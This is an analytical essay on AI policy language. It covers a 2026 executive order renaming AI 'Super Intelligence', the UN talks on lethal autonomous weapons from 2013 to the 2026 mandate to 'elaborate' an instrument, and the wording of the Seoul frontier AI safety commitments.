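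A week later Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to use the new term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which is the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system, such as an email spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people.

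Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, and whether anyone should build it is one of the main disputes in AI policy. The order defines "Super Intelligence" so broadly that every agency that uses a spam filter already has it. If an official writes about "preparing schools for Super Intelligence", the phrase is accurate under the order's definition, but a reader who knows the usual meaning may think the disputed technology has arrived.

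Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. However, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one. The State Department extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and job titles but exempted legal language and historical records, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*.

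Compliance has been uneven. Giella found a State Department page that described an agreement on the AI supply chain as a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

The old name was not neutral either. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, notes that the computer scientist John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal, largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Sinha argues that such terms distort how people understand the technology and misdirect regulation. This is plausible, but no experiment has yet tested the new label, and Carpenter found that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not make Americans more hostile to them. "Super intelligence" could also alarm people. In December, Trump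 said the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

The double meaning could cause more trouble in legislation than in public opinion. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. In the usual sense of the word, a ban would stop companies from building systems that surpass people, but in the order's sense it would outlaw spam filters and weather forecasts, which makes the proposal easy to ridicule. A bill can avoid this problem by defining superintelligence by what a system can do.

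## How did the early UN talks on autonomous weapons define the available options, 2013 to 2023?

For ten years, diplomats at the UN discussed autonomous weapons under a series of short mandates. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted them by consensus, so the wording had to be acceptable both to states that wanted a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and to states that wanted no new rules.

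### "Emerging technologies in the area of"

The first mandate, of 15 November 2013, set up a four-day informal meeting the following May on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. France's ambassador had proposed this wording after informal consultations, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) reports. Delegates could raise almost any question, but the meeting would produce only the chair's own report of what they had said.

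The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a ban before anyone deployed autonomous weapons. In *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013), it still welcomed the mandate as the start of a process that should lead to a ban.

The talks covered "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). "In the area of" made the subject technologies related to LAWS, so a state could take part without conceding that such weapons existed or that it was building any. "Lethal" shifted the focus away from weapons that only injure people or destroy equipment. "Emerging" suggested that the technology lay in the future and drew attention away from systems already in use, such as air defences that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order.

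States on both sides of the debate over a ban used the claim that lethal autonomous weapons systems did not yet exist to support their position. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) reported that Ecuador and Egypt, which favoured a ban, agreed on this point with Russia and the United States, which did not favour one, at the third informal meeting in April 2016. Supporters of a ban argued that states should act before armies had any such weapons to give up, as they had done with blinding lasers. Russia argued for waiting, and that December it called formal talks "premature".

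### Definitions first, rules later

Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on how one defines them. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) compares two official definitions. The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Britain required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction".

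The difference matters for a weapon such as Israel's HAROP, a munition that circles in the air until it attacks. Its manufacturer says it "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets". A ban based on the American definition could cover the HAROP, which Israel, India and Azerbaijan had all operated by 2018, while a ban based on the British definition might not cover any weapon that an army owned.

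If states have to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before they discuss rules, a government that wants no rules can block them by finding fault with each definition, without arguing against the rules themselves. Governments acting in good faith can also struggle to agree, because a government that doesn't know whether a definition will trigger a ban or only a duty to carry out tests has good reason to hold out for a narrow one.

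In April 2016, delegates argued less about how to define autonomy than about whether to define it at all, according to Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016). Those who opposed defining it, including several civil society groups, feared that trying to agree on a definition would bog down the talks.

The counterargument is that states can't regulate what they haven't defined. The chair of the April meeting, Michael Biontino of Germany, reported that some states wanted a ban and others a moratorium. Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* says in its summary of his report that all such proposals need a working definition. An army that accepts a ban must know whether its missile defences are still legal, and a vague ban would let each state exempt its own weapons.

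This is a good argument for having a definition before a ban takes effect, but not for having one before negotiations begin. Chile made roughly this point in 2021 when, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, it proposed leaving the definition until states were negotiating a treaty. The exact boundary also matters less if the rules cover how armies use these weapons instead of how autonomous the weapons are, an approach many delegations favoured by 2021. Delegations still disagreed about the word "lethal", which India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping and most others wanted to drop.

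### A group to explore options

The mandate for 2016 repeated the earlier ones almost word for word, but added that the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", according to UNODA. They used this power to propose a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that would "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The CCW's review conference, held every five years, created the group that December. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017.

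A treaty was now one of the possible options, but the group had no authority to negotiate one. It could only make recommendations, and the CCW's members would then have to agree, again by consensus, to act on them.

Wareham (2017), in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reports that Russia was the only country that spoke on the subject at the conference without supporting the new group. In April a Russian delegate had warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion. In December Russia objected until the president was about to bring down the gavel, then announced that it would "simply abstain". This allowed the group to be approved, because consensus requires only that nobody objects. The mandate's modest wording probably made it easier for Russia to abstain.

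The experts' recommendations also show how consensus weakened the wording on human control. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reports that, since the first meeting in 2014, the main point of agreement had been that people must keep "meaningful human control" over decisions to attack. Most states embraced the phrase in 2016, although nobody had defined it. The United States preferred "appropriate human judgment". The recommendation referred to "appropriate human involvement", which a state could satisfy with less than control.

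In 2018 the GGE listed the proposals before it, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises:

- a legally binding instrument that would prohibit or regulate LAWS;
- a political declaration of principles, such as the need for human control;
- further discussion of how people and machines interact and how existing law applies;
- no further legal measures, because existing law is sufficient.

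The list shows that a treaty was under consideration, but not that some options were much harder to adopt than others. A treaty or a declaration needed every state's consent, whereas "no further legal measures" was also the default if states failed to agree, so its supporters didn't have to persuade the others.

### Rival accounts of the problem

Behind these options lay four frames, each with its own account of what needed fixing.

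| Frame | What is the problem? | What is the remedy? | Who used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" | Machines will decide whom to kill | A pre-emptive ban | The campaign, and 19 states by the end of 2016 |
| Existing law | Some weapons or uses may break the laws of war | Apply those laws, and explain them in a manual if necessary | Russia most firmly |
| Meaningful human control | People may lose control over the use of force | A duty to keep control, with or without a ban | Most delegations by 2021 |
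| Military benefit | Hasty rules may rule out weapons that are more accurate and protect troops | Voluntary standards, such as a code of conduct | The United States, and other military powers to varying degrees |

Many delegations combined these options. In 2016 Switzerland and seven other states, including Brazil and South Africa, presented a joint statement that stressed compliance with existing law and proposed sharing best practices and technical standards. Wareham records the campaign's view that this would not be enough "unless the best practice is a ban".

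In 2021 both sides set out their legal arguments in written submissions, which Bruun summarises. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand argued that the laws of war require value judgements that nobody can delegate to a machine, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Russia replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks could improve compliance.

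These positions conflict less than they seem to. A sensor may recognise a tank more reliably than a frightened soldier does, but be useless for weighing the tank's destruction against the lives of people in the house next door. The underlying disagreement is over whether the law governs only the results of an attack or also who makes the judgement. Better technology could meet every legal objection in the first case, but in the second no improvement in accuracy would be enough.

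The campaign against autonomous weapons argued that they would be unlawful because machines would be unable to tell civilians from combatants. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had succeeded with the same principle. But Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this argument makes autonomous weapons acceptable once people believe they can make the distinction. They would put human dignity first, on the grounds that letting a machine decide to kill treats a person as an object, however accurate the machine is.

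The argument from dignity would still hold if the technology improved, but it has other weaknesses. It is less settled in the laws of war than the duty to spare civilians, and it has little bearing on a weapon that attacks only missiles or empty vehicles. Opponents can also question whether a soldier killed by an artillery shell fired from 20 kilometres away dies with more dignity than one killed by an autonomous weapon.

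The comparison with landmines raises further problems for a ban. A mine is a recognisable object that causes recognisable injuries, and photographs of its victims helped to change opinion. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, often through software, and it leaves no characteristic wound. The image used instead, the killer robot, comes from science fiction, which makes the subject easier to dismiss as remote. Under a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, states would not have to sort them into robots and everything else.

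The "killer robots" frame was useful in some ways. According to Duck of Minerva, critics had often confused autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones until a Human Rights Watch report clarified the idea. The campaign's message also changed. At the end of 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* called for a mix of prohibitions and positive obligations and condemned "digital dehumanisation", which is close to an argument from dignity.

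### The eleven guiding principles

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, listed in the United Nations' *Final report* (2019). The GGE had agreed on ten of them in 2018 and then added one on how people and machines interact. Under the principles, the laws of war apply fully to LAWS, and human responsibility for decisions to use weapons "must be retained". States should guard against hacking and theft by terrorists, consider how the technology might help them comply with the law, and avoid hampering its peaceful uses.

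Treaty supporters could cite the principles on human responsibility, while sceptics could cite them on existing law and potential benefits. Neither side got its preferred remedy. The principles contain no prohibition specific to LAWS and do not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

One principle makes risk assessment part of the "design, development, testing and deployment cycle" of new weapons technology, which presupposes that such a cycle will happen. But another requires states to determine whether the law would forbid a new weapon "in some or all circumstances", so the principles as a whole leave open whether a weapon will be deployed. States could agree on the principles without defining lethal autonomous weapons systems because most of them restated duties that states already had for every weapon.

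The members affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so the principles were not supposed to limit what states could agree later. By 2021, however, some states were judging new proposals against them. That year, India, Turkey and the United States objected that a draft political declaration went too far, and wanted one based on what states had already agreed, including the principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that merely repeating the principles would ignore the progress made since.

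### The mandate that failed in 2021

The principles came with a new two-year mandate for the GGE to make recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework". States that thought existing law was enough could stress clarification, and those that wanted new law could stress development. The recommendations were due at the next review conference, in December 2021.

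That year's chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, proposed a political declaration, followed by a mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". Brazil, Chile, Mexico and the African Group were among those who wanted to go further and negotiate a legally binding instrument. The United States objected that the word "instrument" already suggested a treaty, and that a mandate should not prejudge the outcome. Russia rejected the plan and asked to renew the 2019 mandate.

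The GGE ended without recommending any mandate. Informal consultations then produced a compromise, which the review conference adopted. Under it, the group would meet in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the CCW's existing protocols. Because those protocols are binding, treaty supporters could still use them as a basis for a new one, while the phrase "possible measures" allowed opponents to settle for much less than a treaty. The group got ten days, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

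The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "ambiguous" and accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. It counted 68 states in favour of a legal instrument. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

States that resisted a treaty were open to other measures. Bruun reports that the United States worked hard to promote a code of conduct and that Russia was willing to support a non-binding manual or compendium. These states could also argue that a treaty drafted too early might ban weapons that would have spared civilians. Consensus also has a purpose, because rules on these weapons would achieve little if the countries building them didn't join.

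Earlier campaigners had accepted that risk. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt there and negotiated elsewhere, while those concerned with autonomous weapons stayed for two review cycles.

### What armies did in the meantime

Under the default of no new rules, the situation still changed because states went on developing the weapons. Bode and Huelss argue that this work itself creates norms. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally or legally right and are debated in public, from procedural norms, which concern what works well within an organisation. Armies set procedural norms as they design, test and use weapons, usually without much public attention.

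Suppose an air defence crew has ten seconds to approve each shot. Human approval starts to look like a delay, so designers reduce it to a chance to cancel the shot. Training manuals then describe this as normal supervision. When diplomats later ask what "meaningful human control" requires, officers can point to an established practice that appears to meet the standard, and so a procedural norm comes to define a fundamental one.

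Bode and Huelss draw partly on American drone strikes. In their view, these have made the further spread and use of drones harder to challenge, without creating customary international law. Their later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, applies the argument to air defence systems, some of which have had autonomous features for decades.

The process is plausible, but it is hard to show that it changed any state's position in the CCW. Governments that invest in a weapon usually oppose a ban on it from the start, so practice and policy may have a common cause. Practice can also provoke a backlash, as it did with chemical weapons, which attracted much of their stigma after armies used them.

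If the argument is right, delay helps the states that want the fewest rules. The earlier example of bargaining under consensus used a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban). A reluctant state whose ideal was 1 would accept anything up to 2. If several years of investment lower its ideal to 0.5, it will accept nothing above 1. The other states will then get less than they could have had at the start, even if their own views and the voting rule stay the same.

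### "Without prejudging its nature"

In November 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave its Group of Governmental Experts its first mandate to prepare the contents of an agreement. The group was to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) records that at the same meeting the members failed to agree even on confirming their rules of procedure.

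The mandate now included the word "instrument", to which the United States had objected in 2021, but the phrase after it addressed the objection by leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a declaration or something else. The GGE could therefore start drafting the rolling text, though it still had no instruction to negotiate a treaty. It was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025" and report to the review conference in 2026.

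This mandate reversed the usual difficulty with definitions. Delegates could now work on the rules, but without knowing what legal force the rules would have. A government might accept a strict limit on targets in a voluntary declaration but refuse it in a treaty. While the form is undecided, a cautious government will bargain over each clause as if it were binding. If the result is a declaration, it may be weaker than if states had known from the start that it would be voluntary.

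Settling the form first would have avoided this, but the attempt in 2021 had failed. The 2023 mandate let work continue by postponing the question that divided the members most.

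## How did "negotiate" become "elaborate" in the autonomous weapons text of 2024 to 2026?

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had three years, with ten days of meetings each year, to draft the elements that its 2023 mandate called for. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a first text in 2024 from states' proposals and revised it until September 2026. That November, the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had to decide whether to start turning the elements into a treaty.

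### What the rolling text contained

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, has five parts, which delegates called boxes:

- Box I describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS).
- Box II affirms that the laws of war apply to these systems.
- Box III contains prohibitions and a requirement for human control.
- Box IV covers legal reviews, testing, training and bias.
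- Box V covers responsibility and the investigation of possible violations.

Many of the prohibitions in Box III restate existing law. One forbids the use of any LAWS that is "incapable of being used in compliance with" the laws of war. A government that considers its own weapons lawful would give up nothing by accepting this prohibition.

Another paragraph went further because it applied before anyone had used a weapon. Under it, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" unlawful systems, except for the few they need for training or developing countermeasures.

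Box III also listed ways to maintain "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that a system could not significantly change its own mission through machine learning unless a person intervened, and that it could be switched off in time or disable itself. These measures were more specific than anything in the 2019 guiding principles, but because they followed the words "States should", they would have read more like advice than duties even in a treaty.

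The text opened with a note that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so delegations could accept a paragraph in 2025 and reject it in the last week of the talks. This makes compromises easier to explore, since an early concession isn't final. It also gives leverage to any delegation willing to object at the end, when the others could lose three years of work.

### More support, and a dispute over "control"

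In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) identifies this as a highlight of the session. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, puts the number of supporting states at 46 at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined at the March 2026 session, many through a statement by the African Group, and four more had joined by 4 September, for a total of 76. Of these, 70 were among the CCW's 128 parties.

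Seventy parties are a majority, which would have been enough to open negotiations if the CCW decided by vote. But these states had agreed to negotiate "an instrument", and some had not explicitly asked for a binding one. They had also endorsed versions of the text dating from May 2025 to 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session, so their endorsements do not cover the changes delegates made later that week.

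The March session also showed how far apart states were on human control. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the United States rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith and care describe an operator's attitude rather than what she can do to the weapon. An officer who carefully launches a weapon she cannot then stop might therefore meet the American standard, but it is harder to argue that she controls it.

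Many delegations rejected the American phrase as too weak. Others objected to "control" because it does not appear in existing law. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard can meet new problems, not whether its wording is already in a treaty. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". Varella, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, links the American position to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its AI model for fully autonomous weapons. If she is right, the disagreement over the word stemmed from what the military wanted to be free to do.

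### A paragraph with no acceptable verb

On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft of the group's report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records his explanation. He had removed the paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling because some delegations could not accept "shall", which they felt "implies treaty language", but replacing it with "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". He suggested that the paragraph might return in future negotiations.

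This resulted from the mandate's compromise. Because the group was not supposed to prejudge the instrument's nature, opponents of a treaty could call a binding verb premature. Treaty supporters could reply that a voluntary verb would weaken duties that states already had. No verb was neutral, so states lost a paragraph in 2026 over the question they had postponed in 2023. States that wanted no limits on manufacturing might have opposed the paragraph anyway.

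Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but were willing to continue. Switzerland called what remained a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that more cuts could endanger the whole package. Portugal said that because delegates were not negotiating a treaty, they had "added room for flexibility", and France made a similar appeal. By the same reasoning, opponents of a treaty could have accepted "shall", but they had a reason not to, because other states planned to use the text as the starting point for a treaty.

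The next day, two diplomatic sources said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had also formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

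The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. One of the last changes was to the description of LAWS, which the December 2025 draft had called a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The version of 5 June 2026 still required functional integration, but the adopted report describes weapons and components "operating together". In den Bosch told delegates that the meaning was the same. Aurel Sari disputes this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The older wording would exclude the station from the weapon system because the battery does not need it, but the new wording might include it.

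Sari adds that the new description depends on what a combination can do. Equipment in a network of sensors and software might therefore count as part of a weapon if it could contribute to an attack, and a state might have to review its legality. So this late change may have widened the text's reach, although cutting the paragraph on manufacturing narrowed it.

The adopted description also refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", a condition absent from the main sentence of the December draft. On a plain reading, the description still covers a lethal weapon that an army uses only against empty vehicles, because the weapon can kill, but not a system that can only jam or disable equipment.

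In den Bosch presented the report to diplomats preparing for the November conference. He called it a "monumental result" and listed human judgement and control among the agreed elements, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American attempt to remove "control" had apparently failed. Austria's delegate was less satisfied and spoke of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

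The experts recommended that the conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group should continue. They did not recommend negotiations and left the choice of verb to the conference.

### Two proposals and an agenda dispute

Treaty supporters moved first. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. A protocol is a binding agreement attached to the CCW, like the one on blinding lasers.

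On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on new weapons, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, ending in a "draft protocol". The US State Department told Løvold that it did not comment on ongoing negotiations (*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

Before delegates could discuss either proposal, they had to adopt an agenda. Russia wanted to restrict observers, mainly the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Under the Russian conditions, as reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), observers would speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that they had broken this rule, the chair would have to stop the whole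 observer session.

Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Britain objected that making observers wait until last "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States also criticised the conditions, so it did not side with Russia on everything.

The dispute disrupted the opening day, as Arete News reported. It could have used up all five days. The previous week, the same Russian demand had prevented two CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, from adopting agendas before they ended. Those meetings make it less likely that Russia invented the dispute to stop a treaty on autonomous weapons. Whatever Russia's motive, the delay took time that treaty supporters needed more than Russia did, because without agreement there would be no new mandate and no new rules.

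### The last night, draft by draft

By Tuesday, delegates were discussing the mandate. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, according to Løvold, and a dozen states wanted the faster timetable. The text changed repeatedly over the next few days, and the table follows his account of the changes. None of these versions would have obliged a state to accept the result, and under each, a single state could still have blocked the final text.

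| When | Proposed wording | What states would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 | Work out a treaty |
| Evening of Thursday 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Unsettled, from working out a treaty to continuing the task of 2023 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Work out a treaty that mainly spells out existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
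| Night of Friday to Saturday | Negotiate a "protocol" | Work out a treaty |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | Work out a text that would become a treaty unless states agreed otherwise |
| Later still | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Work out a text with some binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Work out prohibitions and restrictions, which might be voluntary |
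| By 3:30, and as adopted | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Work out a text whose content and legal force remain open |

Løvold reported on closed-door talks in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. News organisations confirm the beginning and end of the sequence he describes. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that seven countries had proposed negotiations and that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the deal was reached at 4:30 on Saturday morning. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, gives a similar time and also uses the verb "elaborate".

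The legal news service Jurist refers to the UN's draft final document for the two-year mandate and reports that states postponed the choice between a binding and a non-binding text. This supports the last row of the table but can't confirm the intermediate rows, because a final document records only the wording states adopted, not the wording they discarded. Løvold's account is the only source for those rows and for the times.

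### How much did the verb matter?

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the hallways that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. If that rumour was accurate, replacing "protocol" with "instrument" could not have won Russia's consent, because the text still said "negotiate". The majority gave up "protocol", the more valuable word, and then lost "negotiate" as well.

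A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted the convention. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva text had dropped its reference to a protocol before the verb changed, so it no longer gave any assurance that the work would end in binding rules.

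The verb "elaborate" wasn't new to the CCW either. Under the 2021 mandate, quoted in United Nations (2022), the experts were to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The 2023 mandate, quoted in United Nations (2025), had them "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. Their task therefore moved from possible measures to elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to an instrument. The new mandate looks like a retreat when compared with Schialer's proposal, but like slow progress when compared with the two earlier mandates.

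The "presumption of a protocol" is the clearest example in these talks of language that sets a default. It would have made a treaty the starting point and left opponents to argue for something weaker. But the CCW has no body that could enforce a presumption, so a state that disliked it could still have refused to adopt the finished protocol, leaving no instrument at all. The phrase would have made that refusal more visible and perhaps more embarrassing.

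The debate over what the text should do contained a second presumption, in favour of existing law. By Thursday, one draft sentence suggested that a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" the law, with new rules only "where necessary". Supporters of each new rule would then first have to show that existing law was inadequate. Russia and the treaty supporters had disagreed for years about whether it was, so a mandate with that sentence would have carried the same argument into the negotiations.

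### Progress or failure?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. They noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. The UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

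The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Before the conference, it had said that states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified, and the adopted mandate fails that test.

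These judgements can both be accurate, because Thöni compared the mandate with what consensus allowed and the ICRC compared it with what it thinks civilians need. They differ over whether another two years in the CCW are worthwhile. Switzerland can point out that in September delegates agreed on a description of LAWS, which they had failed to do for a decade. Critics can answer that armies will buy and use more of these weapons in the meantime, and that Russia and the United States have not had to give up anything.

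Russia's refusal to accept "negotiate" in November was consistent with the position it had stated in September. Its delegate said then that he saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the English version in the United Nations transcript. He said human control was important but its forms "should be left up to states to decide", and he argued that LAWS could reduce the harm attacks cause. Russia welcomed the experts' report and wanted the group to continue, provided it remained "a forum for discussions".

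The United States said less in public about its position. It held that the laws of war already provide a framework, and at the conference it proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR. The final mandate is shorter and does not exclude a treaty, so the United States didn't get everything it asked for. Because Russia was already blocking "negotiate", the United States didn't have to show whether it would have done so alone.

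### What remains open until 2028

The GGE will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. It has to agree on what the text contains, and the mandate's main phrase does not require prohibitions or restrictions. Jurist reports that the group will then recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States will make that choice by consensus, and a protocol would bind only the governments that join it.

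Leaving the form until last is likely to bring back the problem that led to the removal of the manufacturing paragraph. Drafters will again have to choose between "shall" and "should" without knowing whether they are writing a treaty. They could write each rule twice, once for a protocol and once for guidelines, but that would give states twice as many sentences to dispute. They could also use verbs such as "is prohibited", which appear in the rolling text and describe existing law, but this works only for rules that every state already accepts.

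If the experts or the states cannot agree by the end of 2028, the default is no new rules, as it was in 2013. The CCW can then adopt another mandate or none.

Some treaty supporters want to change that default. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW, modelled partly on the 1997 landmine treaty. If enough states began one before 2028, it could produce new rules even if the Geneva talks failed. Those rules would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, but the prospect of them would give both countries a reason to care what the CCW's text contained.

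## How do frontier AI safety commitments treat continued development?

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include a promise by companies that build frontier AI to stop development in some circumstances. Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 organisations had accepted the commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu. Others had joined by February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and they gave each signatory until the Paris summit to publish its own safety framework.

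### What the companies promised in Seoul

The text, which AGORA reproduces, opens with a promise to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". This promise covers only how companies develop AI, so development continues whether they keep it or break it. Another sentence lists good safety practices, such as testing models and protecting them from theft. The last item on that list, read literally, commits companies to building and deploying frontier AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

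Eight numbered clauses follow. Each leaves something important to the company.

| Clause | What companies promise | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks, including before deployment | When to assess them before and during training |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | To explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
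| IV | To go ahead only if the remaining risk is below the thresholds | Whether it is |
| V | To keep improving their tests and safeguards | How much to spend |
| VI | To keep to clauses I to V and give people the job of doing so | Who gets the job |
| VII | To publish how they carry all this out | What is too risky or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks | Whether outsiders take part at all |

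Clause II matters most because everything in clause IV depends on it. Suppose one company treats a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe as intolerable and another sets its threshold at 1 in 100. The first company must hold back a model with a risk of 1 in 200, while the second can proceed with it, and both comply with the commitments. Under the commitments, companies should take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but they don't need anyone else to approve the thresholds they choose.

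Under Clause IV, companies must set out the processes they intend to follow if a model reaches a threshold, and may continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". This puts the burden of proof on a company that wants to proceed. If it can't tell how large the remaining risk is, it has to wait. The clause then adds that "in the extreme" companies will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can bring the risk below the thresholds.

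The phrase "in the extreme" makes the cases in which companies would have to stop seem remote, although nobody knew in 2024 whether safeguards would fail to keep up with the new technology rarely or often. Without the phrase, companies would have to stop in exactly the same cases.

The promise is still stronger than anything in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and it has no exception for companies whose rivals continue development. But the preamble allows companies to change how they meet the commitments as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons.

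### Why rivals could agree on "if-then"

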